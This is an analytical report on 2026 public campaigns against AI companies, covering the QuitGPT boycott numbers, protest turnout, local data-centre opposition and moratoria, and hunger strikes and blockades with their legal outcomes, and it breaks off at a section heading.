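QuitGPT's published totals grew quickly but did not always measure the same thing. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported a total of 1.5 million people, including some who had only shared messages about the boycott. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explained the next total, 2.5 million, similarly. Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* could not verify an earlier figure.

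| Date in 2026 | Number claimed | What it counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 12 February | 17,000 | Sign-ups on the campaign's website | Attack of the Fanboy |
| Later in February | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel | Dagens |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, shared messages and other actions | Farrant |
| First week of March | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges and social media posts | FOX 13 |
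| Later | 4.5 million | People who joined through social media or a petition | *Raving Against the Machine* |

Some journalists treated everyone who pledged to boycott ChatGPT as a lost customer. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* first says that 2.5 million users had pledged to boycott ChatGPT and then that they had "already left". The organisers estimate that just over 200,000 subscriptions were cancelled, and Psst had not verified that figure either. King has warned in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* that consumers tend to have "an empowered voice but weak behavioral will".

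Independent data do show a sudden reaction. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) uses estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps. US users deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before, a rise of 295%. QuitGPT's organisers put the rise at nearly 600%. The number of Americans using the app fell 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. But the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so much of the drop may have been the usual weekend lull. Worldwide, daily use rose 3% on Monday. Deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, and many who deleted it may never have paid for one.

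Anthropic gained users at the same time. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) linked its rise to the Pentagon contract. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's.

Card payments are better evidence of lost revenue. Indagari, a data company, examined purchases by about 28 million American consumers and found Claude gaining paid subscribers in record numbers. But TechCrunch's *Claude subscriptions are rising* reported in late March that OpenAI was still gaining new subscribers rapidly. Claude's growth had accelerated before OpenAI announced its deal, and Anthropic had also run popular Super Bowl advertisements and released new tools for programmers and office workers. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT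 has owned* (2026) reported that the number of consumers paying for Claude grew 75% between January and June.

YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed a panel of Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. Among the people who had paid for both, 24.7% were now paying only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. The boycott may have influenced these changes, but so may price or quality. Only about one in eighteen ChatGPT subscribers in the panel had been paying for both services.

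ChatGPT was also losing market share before the boycott. Its share of US use among the seven leading chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, according to Apptopia figures reported by Digiday. Google's Gemini gained much of that share, although Google had no part in the Pentagon dispute. It is therefore hard to say how many customers OpenAI lost because of QuitGPT, though the boycott probably contributed to the surge of deletions.

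### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI did not comment on the campaign when it began. Altman later defended the Pentagon deal by pointing to its limits, and QuitGPT's organisers say he admitted at a staff meeting that he had handled it badly. He did not reverse the decision. In June, as OpenAI considered selling shares to the public, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reported that QuitGPT was still calling for a boycott. Students were still protesting against the contract in August.

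### What a million cancellations would cost

If one million subscribers cancelled $20-a-month plans, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year. That would be about 0.3% of its revenue, if unnamed sources were right when they told Axios in September 2026 that revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. The 200,000 cancellations that QuitGPT estimates would come to $48 million, or less than 0.1%. About 14.6 million subscribers would have to cancel to cut revenue by 5%.

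The organisers claim that their 200,000 cancellations reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, or about $31 for each dollar of annual revenue lost. Investors sometimes value a fast-growing company at 30 times its revenue, but OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so nobody could have observed such a fall. The organisers seem to have calculated the figure from the number of cancellations, which is itself an estimate.

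A boycott could still do more damage than the lost revenue alone if investors took it as a sign that growth was ending. QuitGPT argues that OpenAI is vulnerable because it spends far more than it earns and its users can easily switch. King's results offer some support for this, since boycotts did less harm to the share prices of companies with plenty of spare cash. But investors have so far been willing to cover OpenAI's losses.

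Most of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users do not pay. When nonpaying users leave, OpenAI loses some advertising revenue and perhaps future subscribers, but it also saves the cost of answering their questions. Organizers who want to reduce revenue should therefore count paying customers separately.

### Businesses, governments and investors

A boycott by one organisation can matter as much as one by thousands of individuals. QuitGPT's organisers say that 500 people at the University of Edinburgh have asked the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth more than $1 million a year. It would take about 4,200 individual cancellations to cut OpenAI's revenue by $1 million a year. The university also needs its students and staff more than OpenAI needs any one subscriber. Business customers matter even more to Anthropic, which gets most of its revenue from them, so a boycott by people who use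 Claude at home would leave much of its income unaffected.

Employees and customers of other companies can make similar demands. But a business that has built its software around one model may need months to replace it, and managers may refuse if the alternative is worse. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon would be harder to persuade because they supply computing power to AI companies and earn money by selling access to those companies' models. Microsoft has also invested heavily in OpenAI, so it would hurt itself by withdrawing.

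Governments have leverage beyond what they spend. Even if the Pentagon paid OpenAI the full $200 million in one year, a million subscribers would pay it more over the same period. But the Pentagon can discourage other organisations from buying a company's products, which is why its label threatened Anthropic's business. A federal judge temporarily blocked the label in March. The government had used its power as a customer to punish a company for restricting military use, the opposite of what QuitGPT wanted.

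Investors could make training new models more expensive by refusing to fund it. Once an AI company is listed on the stock market, campaigners can try to influence its share price and approach its shareholders, though a listing also brings in many investors who want rapid growth. The average share-price fall of 0.46% that King found would hardly worry an AI company whose shares often move by more than that in a day. Campaigners would probably do better to persuade a few large funds that a particular practice could lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost contracts.

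### When customers switch to a rival

QuitGPT makes its boycott easier to join by telling people to replace ChatGPT with alternatives such as Claude or Gemini. In The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, the historian Rutger Bregman argues that the great boycotts succeeded because anyone could buy a different coffee or beer. But a subscriber who moves to Claude pays another company racing to build more powerful AI.

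Suppose one million people cancel ChatGPT subscriptions that cost $240 a year. If 800,000 of them subscribe to a rival at the same price and the rest give up chatbots, OpenAI loses $240 million a year. Its rivals gain $192 million, so the industry as a whole loses only $48 million. A rival such as Anthropic might even use its share to train its next model sooner.

Switching works better when the demand is about a company's conduct. If customers leave a company over certain military work and choose one that refuses it, both companies have a financial reason to refuse such work. Similarly, the researchers who boycotted KAIST could withhold cooperation from one institute while still working with others. The method also suits demands about political donations, privacy rules and limits on surveillance, because some companies can behave better than others on these issues.

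Customers could use a boycott to support a conditional pause. If every major AI company but one promised to pause when its rivals did, customers could leave the one that refused. But a boycott would be much harder if all the companies made the promise and kept training models, because customers would have to give up all the leading chatbots, including ones that many of them need for work.

### What other movements have won from companies

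Campaigners in other fields have often gained more by threatening a company's reputation than by reducing its sales. In the 1980s the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, attacked Heinz's StarKist tuna because its suppliers' nets killed dolphins. McDonnell and King recount that the group's director did not expect to reduce revenue noticeably, but thought Heinz would hate being called the world's largest slaughterer of dolphins when it wanted to look healthy and caring. In 1990 StarKist announced that it would stop buying tuna caught in ways that harmed dolphins, and its main American competitors quickly followed.

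Animal-welfare groups later used publicity and threats to companies' reputations to get hens out of cages. In 2015 McDonald's promised to use only cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years, and many other food companies made similar promises. The share of American laying hens kept outside cages rose from roughly 10% in 2015 to about 40% in 2024. State laws banning the sale of eggs from caged hens caused some of the increase, and some companies missed their own deadlines. The campaigns still show that a company can change how it buys a product without giving it up.

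AI companies could change their military contracts or data practices, much as McDonald's switched to cage-free eggs and European supermarkets to food without GM ingredients. Pausing development would be a much larger concession, because customers might leave if a rival released a better model.

Boycotts that reduce sales usually involve customers who are hard to replace. Black passengers made up about three-quarters of bus riders in Montgomery, Alabama, when they began their boycott in 1955, and they stayed away for more than a year. Even then, the buses desegregated only after a Supreme Court ruling. To put similar pressure on OpenAI, QuitGPT would need many more paying customers to join and to stay away for much longer.

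Campaigners have also targeted the businesses that a company depends on. From 1999 a British campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, which tested products on animals, pressed the company's banks, insurers and investors to cut ties with it. Many did, but the government arranged banking and insurance for the company and it survived. Courts later imprisoned several campaigners for intimidation. A government that considers an AI company important to national security might rescue it in the same way.

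People can also easily give a boycott too much credit. Raconteur (2025) notes that activists celebrated when Starbucks lost $11 billion in market value during boycotts in 2023, but analysts thought investors were mainly worried about how many people were visiting its shops. Target's shares fell 40% over a year in which it abandoned its diversity programme and faced a boycott, but new tariffs also hurt the company. Raconteur cites newer research that found boycotts do affect sales, but only briefly.

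King's advice to companies has changed as boycotts have become more common. In Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), he said highly admired companies should concede early, before media attention overwhelmed them. By 2017 he thought a targeted company might do better to "wait it out", because the public moved so quickly from one controversy to the next.

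## Marches, walkouts and local opposition to data centres

Joining a march takes an afternoon, which is a smaller sacrifice for many people than giving up a chatbot they use at work. Yet the best-known marches against AI companies in 2026 drew a few hundred people at most, about as many as might turn up to oppose a single data centre. People at a county meeting can see the officials who will decide, whereas marchers outside OpenAI are usually addressing executives who can ignore them.

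### How many people came

Reports of crowd sizes often conflict, partly because people count at different times. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated that the London march of 28 February had 300 people at its peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including those who came to the discussion afterwards. PauseAI put the march at more than 300 and called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI.

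The counts for San Francisco on 11 July are further apart. Financial Express reported about 400 marchers, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported just over 200, relaying the San Francisco Chronicle. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, photographed the march and wrote only that "hundreds" came. The July march may therefore have been twice as big as the one in March or hardly any bigger.

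In September, Africanews reported "dozens" of marchers. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen at one stop, a technology conference. Zougla (2026) published a report by the news agency AFP on the November protest.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Organiser | Main demand | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI's British group, Pull the Plug and others | Company heads should publicly back a pause | About 300 at the peak (Transformer); more than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the day (Pull the Plug) |
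| 21 March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | Nearly 200 (the organiser, in Financial Express) |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | About 400 (Financial Express); over 200 (Hindustan Times); "hundreds" (Hunter) |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Pause, global treaty and a local state of emergency | "Dozens" (Africanews); about two dozen (Torrez) |
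| 20 October | About 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | Freeze on AI development | About two dozen in San Francisco (KQED) |
| 14 November | San Francisco, with rallies announced in about 20 cities worldwide | Stop the AI Race | US-China treaty against superintelligence | About 150 in San Francisco (Zougla) |

The October walkout took place in the most locations, but the number of locations is a poor guide to turnout. If each of the 50 locations had drawn two dozen people, as San Francisco did, the national total would have been 1,200. Some campuses may have drawn many more people than San Francisco.

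### What research on marches has found

The best-known study of whether marches change votes is *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013). It examined the rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009 by the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. The study compared counties where it rained that day with counties that had been about as likely to get rain but stayed dry. Rain kept people at home whatever their politics, so later differences between the two groups probably came from the rallies. Comparing places with large and small rallies would have proved little, because large rallies tend to happen where many people already agree with the cause.

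In simplified form, the calculation is

votes gained per extra protester = (Republican votes in dry counties − Republican votes in rainy counties) ÷ (protesters in dry counties − protesters in rainy counties).

Madestam and colleagues estimated that Republicans gained well over one vote per Tea Party protester in the 2010 elections. They compared counties that were dry on the day of the protests with similar rainy ones. If, hypothetically, the dry counties had on average 100 more protesters and 500 more Republican votes, the gain would be five votes per extra protester. Good weather also led to stronger local Tea Party groups, and members of Congress voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts.

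The method assumes that rain affected the election only by shrinking the rallies. Jonathan Mellon, a political scientist, has listed nearly 200 other variables that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which could in principle break that assumption. But one wet day in April is unlikely to have changed many votes 18 months later in some other way. A bigger difficulty for AI campaigners is that the Tea Party had friendly television coverage and a major party whose candidates its supporters could vote for.

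Research on the German school strikes for the climate points in the same direction. *The Power of Youth* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2022) used mobile-phone data to estimate how many people from each area had travelled to the strikes. The Green party later gained more votes where more people had taken part. The researchers also found signs that children had influenced their parents and that local newspapers had written more about the climate.

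Gethin and Pons (2024) found much less encouraging results in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*. They followed 14 American movements between 2017 and 2022, including ones on gun control, immigration and the environment. The protests led to bursts of online activity, but only the Black Lives Matter protests after the killing of George Floyd measurably changed opinions or votes. For the other movements, the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. This study is probably a better guide to what a typical movement achieves than those by Madestam and Fabel, which each covered one movement that had already become famous.

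The research group Social Change Lab has found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer. The finding could help organisers choose a message, but it doesn't show whether seeing a march changes anyone's mind.

Even if the Tea Party result carried over to AI marches, their small size would limit what they could achieve. At five extra votes per marcher, a march of 400 people would gain 2,000 votes, which could decide a town council race but rarely a seat in Congress.

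### Joining different grievances

The London organisers drew a bigger crowd by combining PauseAI's fear of losing control of AI with other causes. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with the legal power to decide how companies develop AI. Its founders include Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Lurken said people did not have to choose between present harms and future dangers. Global Action Plan, an environmental group that was coordinating protests against British data centres the same weekend, also supported the march.

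PauseAI's previous London protest, in the summer of 2025, had drawn only a few dozen people. The new allies also brought people who did not follow AI policy. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had dominated the technology news that week, but the marchers Transformer asked about it had not been following the story. Many talked about water, creative work or the pointlessness of AI-generated jokes.

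Their demands were harder to combine. A musician wanted the government to license only legitimate uses of AI, and three picture-book authors and illustrators worried about companies copying their work. One speaker, who had won a lawsuit against Apple over its App Store prices, attacked corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. If the company heads had agreed to a pause, that would have met PauseAI's main demand without resolving the illustrators' complaint.

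Irreplaceable went further by letting local partners choose what to emphasise. At Florida A&M University, students from Dream Defenders protested about surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. In Denver, protesters gathered outside the state's utility regulator and also demanded a statewide halt to data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. The head of the Massachusetts Teachers Association wanted "Schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

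This made it easy for students and teachers to see why a freeze on AI might matter to them, but officials can grant some of these demands without a freeze. New York City, for instance, has stopped many younger pupils from using generative AI at school for a year. On 3 November Google said it would turn off its AI tools for school systems unless administrators turned them on. Eight days later parents' groups still rallied against Google in seven cities, according to Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026). Google could meet all their demands and continue training Gemini.

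A local grievance can bring out a surprising number of people. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) describes how a Connecticut arts school used AI to make a poster celebrating a student, who was upset about it. Nearly 200 students walked out, about as many as had marched through San Francisco in March. They already knew one another and had a principal to complain to, but that access won them little. The school held an assembly whose speaker, one organiser said, had the job of encouraging AI use, and it marked the students who walked out absent.

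### Whether small protests lead to large ones

Organisers of small marches often describe them as the start of something bigger. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British group, said the February crowd would be "tiny compared to what comes next". Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student at the November protest, compared the movement to people whispering, who could make a lot of noise if they kept whispering together.

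The practical argument for holding protests is that they teach people how to find speakers, deal with the police, collect names and choose leaflets that people will take. If a frightening event then makes AI the main news story, a group with a list of volunteers can act quickly, as Germany's anti-nuclear movement did after Fukushima. Seeing a protest may also make passers-by who already agree less shy about saying so.

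Sceptics reply that many large protests did not grow out of a series of small ones. The 2012 campaign against SOPA, an American bill on internet piracy, became huge within weeks as people learned from news coverage and social media why they should care. They argue that a group that has stayed the same size for a year is unlikely to start growing, and that its early work may have achieved little. PauseAI's protests in San Francisco at one point stopped growing at about 25 to 40 people, although the group was expanding to other cities. A small crowd with an unfamiliar message could also put people off, because they might associate it with disorder or hostility to all technology.

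The two sides disagree partly about what counts as groundwork. Large protests against a new railway station in Stuttgart seemed to start quickly, but they followed decades of environmental campaigning in southern Germany. SOPA's opponents could similarly rely on websites with millions of users. Little of this groundwork would have looked like a small protest about the same issue, so both sides can be partly right.

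The Tea Party study offers organisers some support, since better turnout at the first rallies led to stronger local groups later. But several hundred thousand people attended those rallies. The San Francisco marches have been much smaller, and turnout hasn't grown steadily. It went from about 200 in March to between 200 and 400 in July, then dropped to a few dozen in September before recovering to 150. The September march was on a Thursday, though, while the other three were on Saturdays.

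### Why data centres are within reach

*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) calls power and grid capacity the main constraint on where companies can build data centres. Local officials often decide whether a project may use a site, and they live among the voters who decide whether they stay in office. Residents can therefore try to block a project by persuading these officials, without having to persuade OpenAI or Congress.

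Pressure on local officials has worked in some places and failed in others. Tom's Hardware reports that New Brunswick's council had considered a data centre for a 22-acre site but required a park there instead after fierce opposition. In Box Elder County, Utah, hundreds of people opposed a data centre for the military, and some chanted "shame" at the three commissioners, who approved it anyway. One commissioner said that people have property rights and can do what they like with their land, according to Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026).

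Most of the opposition comes from residents' complaints about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution from backup generators, and has little to do with superintelligence. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from an xAI site. By the end of March 2026, the United States had 833 active opposition groups, up from 396 three months earlier, according to Fortune (2026).

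Data centres can also benefit local communities by bringing jobs and a lot of tax revenue. In counties that get their first large data centre, private employment rises by 3.5% to 5% over five or six years, according to research cited in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition. Its report *Q1 2026* (2026) found that opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in three months. Its earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered 2023 to early 2025. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) gives a total for 2025, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) has figures for the second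 quarter of 2026. The consultancy Carbon Direct (2026) made a separate, much lower count.

| Period | What the count covers | Projects | Announced value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | – | $64 billion | Data Center Watch |
| All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | – | $156 billion | TechRadar |
| January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
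| April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | AI projects blocked, withdrawn or stalled | 46 | More than $170 billion | Carbon Direct |

The value of data centre projects that opponents disrupted was much higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in an average quarter of 2025, but it fell by almost half in the second quarter. The first-quarter figure alone makes the movement look as if it is still accelerating.

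"Blocked or delayed" is also a loose measure, because it covers both projects that lose a few months and projects that will never be built. Reason cites a stricter count by Heatmap News, which found 20 projects cancelled after local opposition. Carbon Direct says cancellations rose from 6 in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 in the first five months of 2026. These figures add up to more than Carbon Direct's own total of 46 projects, so the trend is more believable than the exact numbers.

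### Ballots and moratoria

On 3 November voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41, with voters favouring limits in 40. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45, while FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reported that 44 restrictive measures had passed. Over the whole year, 46 of 47 decided measures went against developers, according to Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

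About 77% of the votes cast on these measures were for restrictions. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, puts the total at 265,967 votes, a tiny part of the national electorate. More than half of the measures began with citizens' initiatives, so many of these places already had organised opponents. But data centres are also unpopular nationally. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey in June, only 21% of people supported building new ones in the United States and 14% would support one in their own community, according to the University of Florida.

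Many of the new rules are weaker than a ban. The most common type limits a data centre's power demand, typically to 25 megawatts, and some measures last only 180 days. A few are much tougher. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio banned data centres outright, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that bans those using the most water for ten years. But National Law Review points out that state law often protects projects that already have approval.

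In July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul paused permits for up to a year for new data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, while officials wrote environmental standards. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) notes that permit applications already deemed complete could go ahead. Maine's legislature had passed a broader moratorium in the spring, covering data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She said it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NY state pauses new large data center projects in US first* (2026). Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that lawmakers in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres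 by July, but most of the restrictions in force were local.

Texas may go further, because Gina Hinojosa won the November election for governor after promising an immediate halt to new data-centre approvals and construction. Greg Abbott, the governor she defeated, had paused new connections between data centres and the state's power grid during an audit. Slade and colleagues, writing for the campaigning outlet More Perfect Union, count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported a federal moratorium. Democrats did well across the country, so these candidates might have won without the issue.

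Developers have fought back in court. Hill County, Texas, withdrew a one-year ban on data centres in rural areas after a developer sued. A county with a small legal budget may give up a case it could win, whereas a state can better afford to defend its rules.

### How far a blocked site reduces construction

Opponents have disrupted only a small share of the data centre projects planned in the United States. Egan, writing for the market-research firm Industrial Info Resources, reports about 1,697 active American projects with planned construction starts between 2025 and 2027, worth just over $1 trillion. The 75 projects that opponents disrupted in early 2026 equal about 4% of that number and 13% of the value. These percentages are rough because the two lists don't cover exactly the same projects. Many of the disrupted projects may still go ahead.

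Developers can replace a blocked site with another one. If *b* is the share of planned capacity that opponents block for good and *r* is the share of it that developers rebuild elsewhere, total capacity falls by

*b* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose opponents block 10% of planned capacity. If developers build 70% of the blocked capacity elsewhere, the planned total falls by 3%. If they build 90% of it elsewhere, the total falls by only 1%.

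Industry figures claim that the relocation rate, *r*, is high, though they have reasons to discourage moratoria. The data centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment elsewhere. Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* quotes Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, as saying that data centres "will just move" to states with friendlier rules. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that developers might build overseas. None of them gave a measured rate.

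Replacement also depends on what else is scarce. If developers are short of transformers, they can send the ones from a blocked site to another project, and total construction may hardly change. They cannot move a grid connection, so blocking one of the few sites that could have a large connection soon would cause a longer delay than blocking an ordinary site. As more towns and states adopt limits, developers will have fewer places to build, and *r* should fall.

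Some data centre projects would be late even without protests. The research firm Sightline Climate expected delays to 30% to 50% of the 140 projects due to open in 2026, and blamed power constraints and equipment shortages as well as community opposition (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 of the 16 gigawatts due that year showed no sign of construction in February. Despite these delays, American spending on data centre construction was still rising in April, when it was running at $50.7 billion a year.

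Local limits can still make computing power more expensive. National Law Review expects existing data centres to charge higher rents as new ones become harder to build. That would hurt an AI company that rents its computers, but help one that already owns plenty or has its permits. Developers can win over some opponents by generating their own electricity or paying for grid upgrades.

The effect on AI is even smaller, because data centres also run websites, video and ordinary business software. AI accounts for 15% to 20% of their electricity use, according to a study by the insurer Allianz Trade cited by Hürriyet Daily News, although its share is probably much higher at the newest and largest sites. Even at those sites, much of the computing goes into answering users' questions. A company short of computing power could limit free use of its chatbot before slowing the training of its next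 model.

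## Hunger strikes, blockades and the effect of violence

A few opponents of AI have gone without food for weeks, blocked office doors and served time in jail. No company has publicly met their demands, though they have had a lot of press coverage for so few people.

### Two hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and began a hunger strike, eating nothing for 30 days. He had left Stop AI the previous month amid disputes within the group. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives and to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Dario Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day he gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting,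 and he said he would fast until he got one. Morgan found that the company never responded.

Michaël Trazzi began a second strike a few days later outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi made a smaller demand, that Demis Hassabis publicly commit to a conditional pause. Stop the AI Race now makes the same demand. After about a week Trazzi fainted and two doctors advised him to stop, but Sheremet continued without him.

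Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, a post announcing his documentary about the protest, Trazzi also lists coverage by The Telegraph and Sky News. He says that some DeepMind employees supported him internally, but doesn't say how many. Morgan reports that DeepMind did not respond either, although it gave The Verge a press statement.

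Hassabis expressed support for a collective pause four months after the strike, but he might well have done so even if nobody had fasted. In the same answer, quoted more fully in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he said it had always been his dream that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close.

### What a fast can show, and whom it can move

Going without food for a month is better evidence that a campaigner believes AI might kill everyone than just saying so. Suppose an observer thinks a campaigner is equally likely to be sincere or posturing. Suppose also that one in 1,000 sincere campaigners would fast for a month, compared with one in 100,000 posturing ones. After the fast, the observer should be 99% sure that the campaigner is sincere, but will have learned almost nothing about whether the campaigner is right.

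In 2022 Reichstadter fasted for two weeks to get the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. Someone who knows this may conclude that his hunger strike over AI is better evidence of his unusual willingness to suffer for causes he believes in than of the danger from AI.

A hunger striker can force a concession only from a target that would suffer if the strike went on. A prison is responsible for keeping its prisoners alive, so a death in a cell causes trouble for the government. Gandhi thought that a fast could reform people who loved the person fasting but could not move a tyrant. Anthropic was in neither position, since it had not locked Reichstadter up and didn't need his work, money or good opinion.

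Even a government that holds the strikers may refuse to give in. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death in 1981 without winning political status from Margaret Thatcher's government, which relaxed the rules on prison clothing only after the strike had ended. The strike had more effect outside the prison, where voters elected one of the men, Bobby Sands, to Parliament while he was fasting, and his movement later became a serious electoral force. But Sands belonged to a community that already had strong feelings about the prisoners, and the two men who fasted outside office buildings had no such community.

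An AI company depends on its staff, so a fast could put indirect pressure on it if it moved employees to refuse work or leave. Reichstadter seems to have had this in mind when he told Sheremet that he hoped to find ten people of integrity at Anthropic. Trazzi's claim of support inside DeepMind is encouraging for this theory, but employees risk much less by sympathizing than by striking.

In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, an online discussion from the time, one commenter argued that the strike could not coerce Anthropic, that only people who already agreed would notice it, and that attention would encourage others to harm themselves. The press coverage suggests that the strike reached a wider audience than the commenter expected. The fear of imitation was better founded. Trazzi followed Reichstadter within days, a 71-year-old supporter said she might fast too, and Elliot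 Callender began another strike at Anthropic in November 2026. A second commenter thought people were too quick to dismiss protest, but admitted that research on mass demonstrations might not apply to hunger strikes.

### Stop AI's blockades and the first trial

On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. They wanted the company to close and the government to ban AGI permanently, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Police told them they could continue on the pavement a few feet away. They refused, and police arrested three. OpenAI had not commented when KTVU published its report.

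A blockade like this disrupts a company's work very little. If it kept 500 employees out for two hours, the company would lose 1,000 hours of work, about what one person does in six months, and many of the 500 could work from home. The blockade helps campaigners through the publicity it brings, including coverage of a trial.

In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during an event with Sam Altman and served him with a subpoena to appear at the trial of Stop AI protesters. The incident made national headlines. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time in history that a jury of ordinary people considered the extinction threat from AI.

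Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. She argued necessity, a defence for people who break a law to prevent a greater harm. It seldom succeeds in protest cases because defendants usually have to show that the danger was immediate and that they had no reasonable legal alternative. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her, but the jury rejected the defence (NDTV, *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*). The jurors convicted her in June 2026 on four charges, including trespassing and interfering with a business (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026).

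The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, plus fines she could work off through 128 hours of community service. It also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer said the judge had dismissed the business-interference charge because of free-speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She began her term on 14 August, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI.

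The jury heard Russell's warnings, and the trial got Kaufmyn's into newspapers around the world. David Krueger of Evitable said she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety to get their way. Kaufmyn was disappointed in the jurors. She told a crowd of about 20 that Stop AI was shifting its focus from executives to San Francisco's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

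Stop AI returned to a company's doors on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters. They first held a lawful rally, where former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. At noon, Stop AI's members sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested four of them at the request of the building's owner, took them to a station and gave them citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

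The listing went ahead. As IBTimes UK noted, Anthropic had already acknowledged in its prospectus that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe. The company and the protesters therefore agreed about part of the danger, but blocking the entrance gave Anthropic no new reason to accept a ban.

### Whether disruption costs a movement support

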